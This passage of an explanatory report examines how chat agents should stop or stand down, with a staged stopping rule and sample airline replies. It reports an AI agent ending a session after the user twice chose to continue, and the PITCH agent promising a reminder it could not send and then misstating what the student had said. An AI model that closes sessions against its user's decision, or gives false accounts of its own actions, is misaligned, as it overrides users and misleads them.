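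Critics object that the rule treats software like a person. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a backlash that also concerned users' control over the product. This objection is strongest when the model ends the conversation. People who pay for a tool expect to decide when to stop using it, and a model may mistake a novelist's villain or a desperate person's swearing for abuse.

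Defenders of letting Claude end chats can reply that the user loses very little, since they can start a new chat immediately, and that the rule for imminent risk protects the users who could be harmed most. That protection depends on Claude recognising the risk, and language models often miss indirect signs. The welfare argument also persuades only people who think a model might have interests, though it isn't needed to justify ending a chat at the user's request.

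The case for letting an agent end a chat is weaker for an airline. Someone who loses a chat with Claude can start another, but a customer with a wrong ticket may have no other way to reach the airline at night. Rude customers can have real problems, so a booking agent that can't continue should pass them to a person or arrange a callback before it closes the chat.

### A rule for stopping in stages

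Wang (2026), in *Pingquanqi*, a proposal for governing how agents use people's time, offers a general rule for conversations that are no longer getting anywhere. After each turn, the agent updates the probability that it should stop, using five signs:

- whether the last reply advanced the task;
- the trend in response times;
- repetition;
- signs of frustration;
- how fast the cost in money and the user's time is rising.

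Wang starts with a 0.9 probability that the conversation is productive and a 0.1 probability that it should stop. When the second probability passes 0.7, the agent responds in three stages. It first offers a summary and a pause. If the user wants to continue, it shows how much money and how many minutes the session has used and asks again. If the user declines a second time, it ends the session and saves the state so that the user can resume in a new one.

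Odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, make the update easier to follow:

new odds of stopping = old odds × (chance of the sign if the agent should stop ÷ chance of the sign if it should continue)

The starting odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so the signs together must be more than 21 times as likely in a conversation that should stop as in one that should continue. If each sign is three times as likely, two signs raise the probability to 0.5 and three raise it to 0.75, which triggers the offer. If each is only twice as likely, the agent needs five signs.

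Nobody has measured these ratios. Wang acknowledges that neither the 0.7 threshold nor the weights of the signs are calibrated. The working version counts signs instead of updating a probability. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signs are independent, but repetition and frustration often occur together. By the formula for hand-overs, 0.7 is right only if a needless stop does about 2.3 times as much harm as needless talk, and how the two harms compare will vary between agents.

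The last stage is the most debatable. Wang includes it because a user could dismiss a purely advisory warning forever. But a customer who has refused to stop twice has made a clear choice, and may still need the ticket. In customer service, the better third stage is to offer to transfer the customer to a person. The rule is also unnecessary when the user has already asked to stop, since the agent then doesn't need to estimate a probability.

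### How to stand down

An agent that has recognised an off-script turn can stand down in six steps:

1. Acknowledge what the user said.
2. Suspend the task, including any action that has not finished.
3. Say what it has saved, changed or undone.
4. Ask at most one question, and only if the next step depends on the answer.
5. Leave the next move to the user or to a person.
6. Offer to close with a pre-closing, and answer a goodbye once.

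A question calls for an answer and a pre-closing doesn't, so a message should end with one or the other.

No study has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better support than others. The evidence for acknowledging the turn and leaving the next move open comes from recordings of how people talk, so applying it to a chat window takes some judgement.

Some of the evidence for suspending the task comes from PITCH, where students refused or left when the agent pressed on. But the study covered one agent and 12 students, and nobody compared that agent with a version that stopped. PITCH also supports asking one question at a time, since students who received several at once often answered in pieces. Asking no questions when someone is upset is a matter of judgement.

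The recommendation that an agent say what it has saved or undone is also a judgement, though a sensible one when money is involved. Wang similarly recommends a closing summary of what is done and what remains, but hasn't tested it. The statement must be true, and a language model can't be relied on for that. PITCH told a student that it would make a note to remind them about a database course, though it had no way to do so. The next day it said the student had mentioned no specific task. The software should therefore generate a statement like "nothing is booked" from the airline's records instead of leaving the model to write it.

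The best evidence for the last step comes from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, where people who received a plain farewell usually left within seconds. However, the experiment tested a goodbye, not a pre-closing. Answering a goodbye only once is based on how people close conversations, and would have spared PITCH's users the second "Bye".

Applying the procedure to the five replies gives messages like these. They are written for a case where the customer has not paid, the airline accepts cats on this route, and the chat window keeps its contents.

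| Customer's reply | What stops | What the agent could write |
|---|---|---|
| (A) "Sorry, what?" | The wait for a date | "I'm pricing your flight home. Which day are you coming back?" |
| (B) "Do you allow cats in the cabin?" | The booking, for one turn | "Yes, in a carrier. I've kept your outbound flight. What date would you like to fly back?" |
| (C) "No, I said Leeds, not Leipzig." | The Leipzig booking | "Sorry, Leeds. I've dropped the Leipzig flight, and you haven't paid anything. Does eleven o'clock to Leeds suit you?" |
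| (D) "Forget it." | The booking and perhaps the conversation | "All right, I've stopped. You have no booking and nothing to pay." |
| (E) "I can't do this. My father has just died." | The booking and all questions | "I'm so sorry about your father. I've stopped the booking, and you have nothing to pay. Your details are here if you want them later." |

Replies (A), (B) and (C) need only part of the procedure, because the customer still wants to fly. Rewording the question in (A), returning to the date in (B) and discarding Leipzig in (C) all follow what people do in recorded conversations. Mentioning the kept flight and the payment is a matter of judgement. If the customer in (C) has already paid, the agent should state any fee and then ask only whether to cancel the Leipzig ticket.

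In (D) and (E), the agent stops completely. If the customer in (D) answers "OK, thanks", the agent can say goodbye and then send nothing more. If the customer doesn't answer, it should wait. The message in (E) leaves out even "Is there anything else?", since a grieving person shouldn't have to answer a booking program. This too is a judgement, and a sign of danger would change it. Without one, the airline's software should also cancel the messages it normally sends after a chat, such as a reminder to finish the booking or a request to rate the service.
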